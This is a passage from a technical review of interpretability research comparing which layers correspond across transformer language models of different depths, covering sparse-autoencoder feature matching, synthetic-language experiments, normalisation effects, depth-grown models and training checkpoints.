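Wolfram and Schein report that the most similar layers lie at proportional depths and that no pair of models departs far from this. The first example doesn't fit this well, since it matches layer 10 of 32, at relative depth 0.31, with layer 20 of 42, at 0.48. Under the fractional rule, layer 10 would match layer 13. Both examples fit the output-distance rule exactly, because Gemma has ten more layers and each match is ten layers higher. But Wolfram and Schein present these examples only as illustrations, not as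 the best matches.

Their statistical test can't settle the matter either. For a model with $n$ layers and another with $m \le n$ layers, it compares the average similarity inside a band with the average outside. The band contains every pair of layers $(i, j)$ with

$$j \le i \le j + (n - m)$$

The lower edge of the band, $i = j$, is the absolute rule, and the upper edge is the output-distance rule. The line for the fractional rule runs between them. All 24 models pass the test in every pairing, as they would under any of the three rules. For an 80-layer and a 32-layer model, the band allows each layer of the shallower model 49 possible partners.

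Similarity between neighbouring layers is not enough to explain the diagonal. Wolfram and Schein cut each similarity matrix into blocks of five by five layers and reassembled randomly chosen blocks, which kept neighbouring layers alike but destroyed any large-scale pattern. The real matrices had a stronger diagonal than almost all of the scrambled ones, with a p-value below 0.005 for every pair of models. When they replaced the web texts with random strings of characters, the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers then all resembled each other, because they grouped strings by their last few characters. So the diagonal depends on how models process real text and isn't an automatic result of adding up the layers' outputs.

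They also found that the middle layers of different models resemble each other as much as the first and last layers do. If the models had only their starting point and end point in common, we would expect their middle layers to be less alike.

Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers, and Mistral 7B, with 32, are the most useful pair for choosing between the rules because their depths are so different. The early layers match almost one to one, the middle of Llama is strongly compressed in Mistral, and the late layers are too alike to show much of a diagonal. Wolfram and Schein describe this pattern as typical and say the first 15 to 20 layers generally correspond one to one. If so, layer 15 of Mistral matches roughly layer 15 of Llama, while the fractional rule predicts layer 37 or 38. The remaining 12 to 17 layers of Mistral then correspond to 60 or more layers of Llama.

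That is hard to reconcile with their statement that matches stay close to proportional. They also judged the one-to-one pattern by eye, so the figure of 15 to 20 layers is approximate. Still, the pattern agrees with the finding that word pieces join at the same layer in three sizes of Pythia, and it suggests that stretching applies mainly to the middle layers.

### Matching dictionaries between models

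Sparse autoencoders allow a comparison closer to the level of individual features. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared feature dictionaries from several pairs of models.

They first ran the same text through both models and paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They then dropped features that respond to punctuation or padding, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. Typically, about 20% of the pairs remained.

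Second, they compared how the paired features are arranged in the two models, using the directions stored in each dictionary. SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis) finds linear transformations that align the two sets of directions, then averages the resulting correlations. RSA (representational similarity analysis) measures whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA is 0.70, against a baseline of 0.009 for randomly paired features. RSA is lower, at 0.195, but also far above its random-pair baseline.

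*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, July 2025) applied the same method to Gemma 2 2B and 9B in more detail. The highest SVCCA score, 0.73, was between layer 14 of the 2B model and layer 19 of the 9B model.

The table compares these matches with the predictions of the three rules. Layer numbers start at 0, and the predictions use completed layers. The last three rows show where Son and colleagues found the highest average correlation between the activations of paired features.

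| Models and measure | Layer in first model | Match in second model | Fractional | Absolute | Output-distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M, SVCCA and RSA (Lan and colleagues) | 2 and 3 | 4 to 7 | 5 and 7 | 2 and 3 | 8 and 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B, SVCCA (Lan and colleagues) | 11 | 21 | 18 | 11 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B, SVCCA (Son and colleagues) | 14 | 19 | 23 | 14 | 30 |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B, activations (Son and colleagues) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
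| | 6 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 22 |
| | 22 | 39 | 36 | 22 | 38 |

Only the Pythia matches clearly lie at equal relative depth. In the two SVCCA results for Gemma 2, moving up three layers in the 2B model moves the match down two layers in the 9B model. If the layers really corresponded, the match should move up too. More likely, both pairs belong to a broad region of high scores. Son and colleagues report values of 0.64 to 0.71 across neighbouring pairs of middle layers.

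Middle layers could also score well without a layer-by-layer correspondence. If their dictionaries simply contain more features that are easy to compare, they will score well against many layers. Son and colleagues provide a check on this by comparing groups of features with related meanings, such as emotions or countries, starting from layers 6, 10, 14 and 17 of the 2B model. Under the fractional rule, the best layer in the 9B model should rise from 10 to about 28. For most starting layers, however, the scores peaked between layers 10 and 19.

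Some evidence suggests that layers beyond the middle also match in order. Lan and colleagues found that the last layer of Pythia-70M resembles the later layers of Pythia-160M more than its other layers, and that the same is true of the last layer of the first-generation Gemma 2B and the later layers of Gemma 2 2B. These results support a rough correspondence, but they aren't enough to determine whether the final stage of processing lengthens in proportion to a model's depth or takes up a fixed number of layers.

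In the activation correlations, by contrast, layers 2 and 6 of the smaller model match layers 2 and 6 of the larger one, as the absolute rule predicts, while layer 22 matches a layer close to the output. This pattern is consistent with the 9B model having its extra layers in the middle, and with the earlier counts of single-token features in these two models. But Son and colleagues name only six layers of the 9B model (2, 6, 10, 19, 25 and 39), so each late match could be several layers off. The result for layer 6 is more informative because they also tested layer 10 of the 9B model, which is almost exactly where the fractional rule predicts the match.

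The choice of dictionary adds uncertainty. Lan and colleagues trained two sets of dictionaries on Pythia-70M that differed only in their random starting weights. Comparing the same layer across the two sets gave an average SVCCA score of just 0.376. They trained these dictionaries on relatively little text, so better-trained ones might agree more closely. They also compared Pythia-70M with a copy that had random weights and found very little similarity, so the scores do reflect something the models learned.

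Google trained both Gemma 2 2B and 9B to imitate a larger model, so they are also not independent in the sense that Csordás and colleagues require. This might make their features more alike than those of two models trained separately, though it doesn't determine which layers should match.

### Different depths trained on the same synthetic language

All these comparisons use existing models that differ in width as well as depth, and often in training. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead trained small transformers of different depths on the same artificial data, and they knew how much computation the task requires.

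Each artificial sentence comes from a tree. A symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of those expands into two more, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. Each level has 16 possible symbols, and each symbol can expand in four ways. The two languages share the rules in the upper part of the tree but have different rules and symbols in the lower part. A sentence and its translation therefore have the same abstract structure but different words.

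The best possible way to predict the next token is belief propagation, which passes probabilities up the tree and then back down. On the way up, the algorithm infers increasingly abstract symbols from the tokens seen so far. On the way down, it uses them to work out the next token. For a tree with $D$ levels, this takes

$$(D - 1) + D = 2D - 1$$

steps, or seven for the trees with four levels.

If each layer performs one step, a sentence and its translation should have the most similar representations in the middle of the network, where the model represents the part of the tree they share. Doshi and colleagues found this pattern in eight-layer transformers, where similarity is low near the input, highest in the middle and low again near the output. They also used linear maps to predict the results of each step of the algorithm from the transformer's activations, and found that successive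 layers encoded the results of successive steps.

They then varied the number of layers. In transformers with at least seven, the profile kept its shape and stretched across all the layers. A model with too few layers can't complete all the steps, so its predictions should be worse.

This is the cleanest control for depth so far, because the data are the same and the required number of steps is known. Training seems to spread a fixed computation over the available layers even when the task doesn't require it. A model with many more than seven layers could have finished early and left its last layers idle, as the absolute rule predicts, or left its first layers idle, as the output-distance rule predicts, but neither happened. This spreading supports the explanation Csordás and colleagues give for their diagonal. It also fits the residual cosine test, in which the switch from erasing to strengthening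 stays near the middle of models with very different depths.

The experiment gives weaker evidence about the exact form of the stretching. Doshi and colleagues describe the profiles as qualitatively unchanged and don't fit a rule to the layer numbers. A peak near the middle would also stay there if the first and last few steps kept a fixed number of layers and only the middle grew. It would then become flatter and wider, so the slopes on either side are more informative than the centre.

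The profile also depends on the training data. In these experiments, Doshi and colleagues replaced 10% of the lower branches with their equivalents from the other language. Without such mixed sentences, the models tended to learn a shortcut that does the whole downward pass in a single final step. The shortcut needs only five steps for the same tree, and similarity then peaks in the second-to-last layer. Similarity can therefore peak at very different relative depths in two transformers with the same number of layers.

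Unlike natural text, these artificial sentences all have the same length and tree shape, which matters for the result because the model never has to work out which tokens belong together. Doshi and colleagues partly addressed this difference by also testing trees in which each symbol can expand into two or three others. The middle peak remained, but they varied the number of layers only with the fixed trees.

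A larger difference is that the artificial task has a best possible solution. Once a model can carry out all seven steps, extra layers have nothing new to compute and can only change how the work is divided. Natural language has no known limit of this kind. A deeper model can use its extra layers to learn facts and patterns that a shallower one never learns, instead of spreading out simple steps. This may be why Pythia joins word pieces by the same layer at every size tested, while the small transformers spread their whole computation across the available layers.

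## How architecture and training move the transitions

Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B join word pieces seven layers apart, although both have 32 layers. To find out what causes such a gap, researchers have to train models that differ in only one choice. A few such experiments have tested normalisation, growing a model during training, and trading width for layers. Most measure how much each layer contributes, which is only indirect evidence of where feature types change.

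### Why later layers change the residual stream less

Most current models are pre-norm, which means that they rescale the residual stream to a standard size before attention or the MLP reads it. Treating a whole layer as one step,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1}))$$

Every layer receives an input of the same size, so at the start of training every layer's output has about the same size $c$, as Csordás and colleagues point out. The stream itself is never scaled back down. If the outputs point in unrelated directions, they are nearly perpendicular to one another, and their squared lengths add up:

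$$\lVert h_\ell \rVert^2 \approx \lVert h_0 \rVert^2 + \ell c^2$$

When the embedding $h_0$ is small, the length of the stream is about $c\sqrt{\ell}$. The relative contribution of layer $\ell$ is then

$$r_\ell \approx \frac{c}{c\sqrt{\ell}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}}$$

or 0.50 at layer 4 and 0.17 at layer 36. *ResiDual* (2023) proves a formal version for independent outputs of equal variance, and *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) also derives a variance that grows linearly with depth.

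This contribution depends only on the layer number, and $L$ appears nowhere in it. But with relative depth $x = \ell/L$, the same curve is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{L}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{x}}$$

so changing $L$ changes the height of the curve and leaves its shape alone. For example, a 12-layer model has contributions of 0.41 at half depth and 0.29 at the end, and a 48-layer model has 0.20 and 0.14, half as much each time. If a researcher divides each curve by its final value and plots both against relative depth, they coincide, even though nothing in either model happens at a fixed fraction of the layers.

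The choice of threshold then decides which rule seems to hold. The contribution falls to 0.25 at layer 16 in every model with at least 16 layers, as the absolute rule predicts, but it falls to twice its final value at layer $L/4$, as the fractional rule predicts. Any other power of $\ell$ can also fit either rule, depending on the threshold. Curves that coincide on a relative depth axis after their heights are rescaled are therefore weak evidence for the fractional rule, unless they contain a sharp change, because the position of a sharp change doesn't depend on the curve's height.

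In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative contribution of layers drops sharply near the middle. Csordás and colleagues found that it was fairly steady up to that point, although the formula predicts that it halves between layers 10 and 40. The drop is largest in the attention layers. A model can offset the growth of the stream by learning larger weights in later layers, but weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, discourages this. Normalisation may explain why late layers are weak in general, but the simple derivation doesn't predict a drop at one particular place. The switch from erasing to strengthening, which happens at about the same place as the drop, therefore remains useful evidence for the fractional rule.

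### Changing where and how a model normalises

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, removed single layers from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models and found that removing a deep layer usually made little difference to performance on exam questions. BERT-Large, which normalises after adding each output to the stream (post-norm), showed the opposite pattern. Because BERT differs from the other models in many ways, the researchers also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differ only in where they normalise.

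Removing early layers from the post-norm model had little effect and removing late layers had the most, while in the pre-norm model removing almost any layer after the first had a negligible effect. Both models have the same depth, so the placement of normalisation alone changed which layers the model depends on. The test isn't very sensitive, because models this small do poorly on the school science questions used to score them, and it doesn't identify the features in any layer. But the only post-norm model among the OPT models that Voita and colleagues studied was also the exception in their neuron counts, which suggests that normalisation affects feature types too.

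To make deep layers more useful, Sun and colleagues multiply the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. In a model with 130 million parameters, this reduced the variance at the final layer from about 175 to 25, and removing deep layers did more damage than it did without the scaling. But in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) found that the scaling made deep layers less useful in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, because predictions reached their best accuracy at an earlier layer than in an ordinary model.

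The simple derivation makes the second result less surprising. If a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, layer $\ell$ adds an update of size $c/\sqrt{\ell}$, and the squared length of the stream grows as $c^2(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/\ell)$. At layer 24, the update would be about 0.11 times the length of the stream, compared with 0.20 without scaling, because scaling shrinks the updates more than it shrinks the stream. Any benefit to deep layers must therefore come from how the weights adapt during training, which could differ between a small model trained briefly and a larger one trained on 400 billion tokens.

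### Growing a model from the middle

Kapl and colleagues also provide the best-controlled evidence that training can move a late transition. They compared an ordinary 24-layer model with two models that started shallow and gained layers during training. MIDAS repeatedly copies a block of four layers near the middle and inserts the copy there. Their own variant, LIDAS, copies the layers around the exact centre. The finished models have the same architecture and training data, and almost the same loss on new text (1.96 for the ordinary model and LIDAS, 1.97 for MIDAS).

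A tuned lens, which corrects for differences in format between layers, produced a prediction from every layer. On a task that requires tracking variables, the ordinary model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while both grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The models have the same number of layers, but accuracy levels off about six layers later in the grown models, a shift of a quarter of the stack.

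This measure shows when an answer becomes readable, which may not be when the model stops building features. In a more direct test of when feature building stops, skipping a late layer changed the processing of future tokens more in the grown models than in the ordinary one, so the grown models' late layers still produce results that later tokens use. These models therefore seem to keep building features into later layers, although nobody has sorted their features into types.

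Adding layers during training can also replace one transition with several. In the middle of the MIDAS model, the cosine similarity between attention's output and the residual stream rises within each block of four layers, from around zero or slightly below to slightly above, then drops back in the next block. A search for the layer where attention switches from erasing features to strengthening them could therefore find a candidate in each block.

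*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* reports that in most looped models, attention goes through a full set of stages in every pass through the repeated block. In the Parcae models, these stages resemble those of a control model with the same architecture and parameter count that ran the block only once. A layer's stage therefore depends more on its position within the block than on the number of layers a token has already passed through. Huginn-0125 is an exception, with stages unlike those of any known ordinary model.

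### Trading width for depth

Three studies handle the link between depth and parameter count in different ways.

| Study | Layers | What changes with depth | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty and colleagues | from 1 upwards | MLPs become narrower | parameter count, residual stream width, attention |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 to 70 | the whole model becomes narrower | parameter count (approximately), training recipe |
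| Muhtar and colleagues | 12 to 32 | parameters rise from 0.9 to 2.3 billion | width, training recipe |

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, trained models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. A layer has about $2 d_{\text{model}} d_{\text{ff}} + 4 d_{\text{model}} d_{\text{attn}}$ parameters, where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the width of the residual stream, $d_{\text{ff}}$ of the MLP and $d_{\text{attn}}$ of attention. To add layers while keeping the total parameter count about the same, they reduced only $d_{\text{ff}}$. The best depth for predicting text was 5 layers at the smallest size, 12 at the middle size and 24 at the largest.

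Petty and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to interpret new combinations of familiar words. On one of these tasks, turning sentences into logical formulas, accuracy improved little beyond four to six layers at all three sizes. This resembles the absolute rule, but it shows how many layers a model needs in total, not which layers perform the task. They measured performance and did not look for feature types.

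Their design would suit a study of features well. Models in the same size class have the same residual stream width regardless of depth, so sparse autoencoders could have the same number of directions per dimension in shallow and deep models. Gemma Scope dictionaries of equal size don't. Researchers could also use their method of comparing checkpoints with equal loss, to avoid mistaking a better model for a deeper one. The narrower MLPs would still complicate neuron counts.

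*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a wider range of depths, with released checkpoints for ten architectures of about 400 million parameters each. If a transition falls at layer 4 of the 16-layer model, the fractional rule predicts layer 17 or 18 of the 70-layer model, the absolute rule predicts layer 4, and the output-distance rule predicts layer 58. An error of one layer in each model would change the fitted slope by at most 0.04, compared with 0.25 for Pythia 1B and 1.4B. Width still falls from 1,216 to 640 as depth rises, so checking for an effect of width would require two models with the same depth and different widths.

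In the same models, the value of extra depth depends on the residual connections. In ordinary pre-norm models, loss rises from 2.759 with 16 layers to 2.782 with 32. With hyper-connections, which carry several residual streams side by side, it falls from 2.729 to 2.699. Loss also falls with depth when each layer can directly use the outputs of all earlier layers. Wang and colleagues report that layers in both designs remain more distinct, while the deep layers of pre-norm models become increasingly alike. Since Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 use related designs, transitions measured in Pythia or Llama may not carry over to them.

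Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, let parameters grow and counted useful layers instead. They replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and called the layer useful if the loss rose by more than 10%. Their table lists 12 of 12 layers as useful in the shallowest model, then 13 of 16, 15 of 24 and 18 of 32. Elsewhere they give scores of 0.75 and 0.53 for the shallowest and deepest models, which would mean 9 and 17 useful layers. Both sets of figures show the useful share falling as models get deeper. If the other layers are all near the output, the end of useful processing moves much less than the fractional rule predicts, but the counts don't show where those layers are.

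The training recipe also changes the number of useful layers. In 16-layer models, moderate weight decay, longer training texts and sharing parts of attention between heads each made one or two more layers useful. So did a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only a few of many small MLPs. Combining such choices in a 32-layer model raised the score from 0.53 to 0.75, or from about 17 useful layers to 24. Muhtar and colleagues got about the same increase from adding 20 layers.

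### Why a contrast between families can't name the cause

Model families differ in many architecture and training choices at once. GPT-2 and Pythia, which appear in many comparisons of depth, differ in at least six ways besides size.

| | GPT-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP | in sequence | in parallel |
| Dropout (randomly switching off units in training) | yes | no |
| Positional encoding | learned | rotary |
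| Embedding and unembedding | one shared matrix | separate matrices |
| Training data | web pages | the Pile, a mix of web pages, books, papers and code |
| Tokenizer | GPT-2 | GPT-NeoX |

Lad and colleagues found that swapping the last two layers severely damaged Pythia's predictions but left most of GPT-2's intact. They suspect that GPT-2 is generally more robust because of dropout, or because its layers have fewer parameters. The comparison can't separate those two explanations, or rule out the other differences in the table as causes.

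Sometimes the architecture allows a definite prediction. In Pythia, the first MLP runs in parallel with the first attention layer and doesn't receive its output, so it has information about only the current token. If attention must deliver the first piece of a word before an MLP can combine the pieces, combining them takes at least two layers. GPT-J has the same parallel design and finishes two-piece words at its second layer, but Pythia finishes them at its fourth, so something other than the parallel design determines the actual layer.

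*Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) found that probe accuracy changes with depth in opposite ways in two models of about one billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy rises sharply in the early to middle layers and then levels off. In Gemma 3 1B, it is highest at the input and falls to chance by the final layer. The paper suggests that Gemma encodes the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. Activations in Gemma models also vary greatly in size between layers, which could weaken a probe trained without rescaling them. Although the two models have similar parameter counts, they differ in depth, width, tokenizer and data, so even if the contrast is reliable, it doesn't show which of these differences caused it.

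A pair from one family can be more informative. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) points out that SmolLM2-360M has 32 layers, while the larger SmolLM2-1.7B has only 24. Pythia-410M likewise has more layers than Pythia-1B. The paper uses the SmolLM2 pair to study repeated words but doesn't locate feature types.

### Checkpoints and fine-tuned versions of one model

Comparing checkpoints of the same model holds the architecture fixed. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and 410M, at four layers in each model. They tracked features across checkpoints by matching their activations, and found about 50 in each model that persisted through most of training. Those in early layers respond to byte boundaries and word forms, those in middle layers to discourse markers such as linking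 words, and those in later layers to broader properties of discourse.

Stecher and colleagues found that 37 of the 51 persistent features in the smaller model and 29 of the 49 in the larger one already existed by training step 1,000 of 143,000. Much of the order from word forms to discourse may therefore form very early. However, they selected these features because they persist, and the many features that appear later could still move a boundary. Four layers are also too few to locate a boundary. The study can't test the fractional rule because they chose layers at similar relative depths in both models.

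Other evidence suggests that the early boundary may move towards the input as training continues. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probed Pythia-6.9B for a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". Accuracy falls with both depth and further training, while accuracy for grammatical endings stays high. The layer where dictionary-form accuracy drops below a fixed threshold would therefore come earlier in the finished model, but it might not move if the threshold were set relative to the highest accuracy at each training checkpoint. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found a similar change in Pythia-1B, from features for specific tokens to features for grammatical groups, but it tracked the change over training rather than across layers.

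Early checkpoints may not have a boundary between feature types. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025), probes identifying a text's language were almost equally accurate at every layer of BLOOM-560M between training steps 1,000 and 10,000.

Fine-tuning seems to move features of the text very little. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes for authorship on base models and applied them to the post-trained versions. On the tokens of the text itself, the average loss across models was at most 0.15 in $d'$ (the distance between two groups relative to their spread) at every depth. The largest single loss was 0.54, in the top layers of OLMo 2. The small average losses agree with the small shifts between training versions of Qwen2.5 on HellaSwag.

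When the researchers swapped activations between the base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, they found the difference between versions in the tokens after the text, from layer 14 onwards. A probe on the last token of a prompt, the position Wu and Wei used to probe for truth, could therefore work best at a different layer in a chat model than in its base model, even if the features of the text itself hadn't moved.
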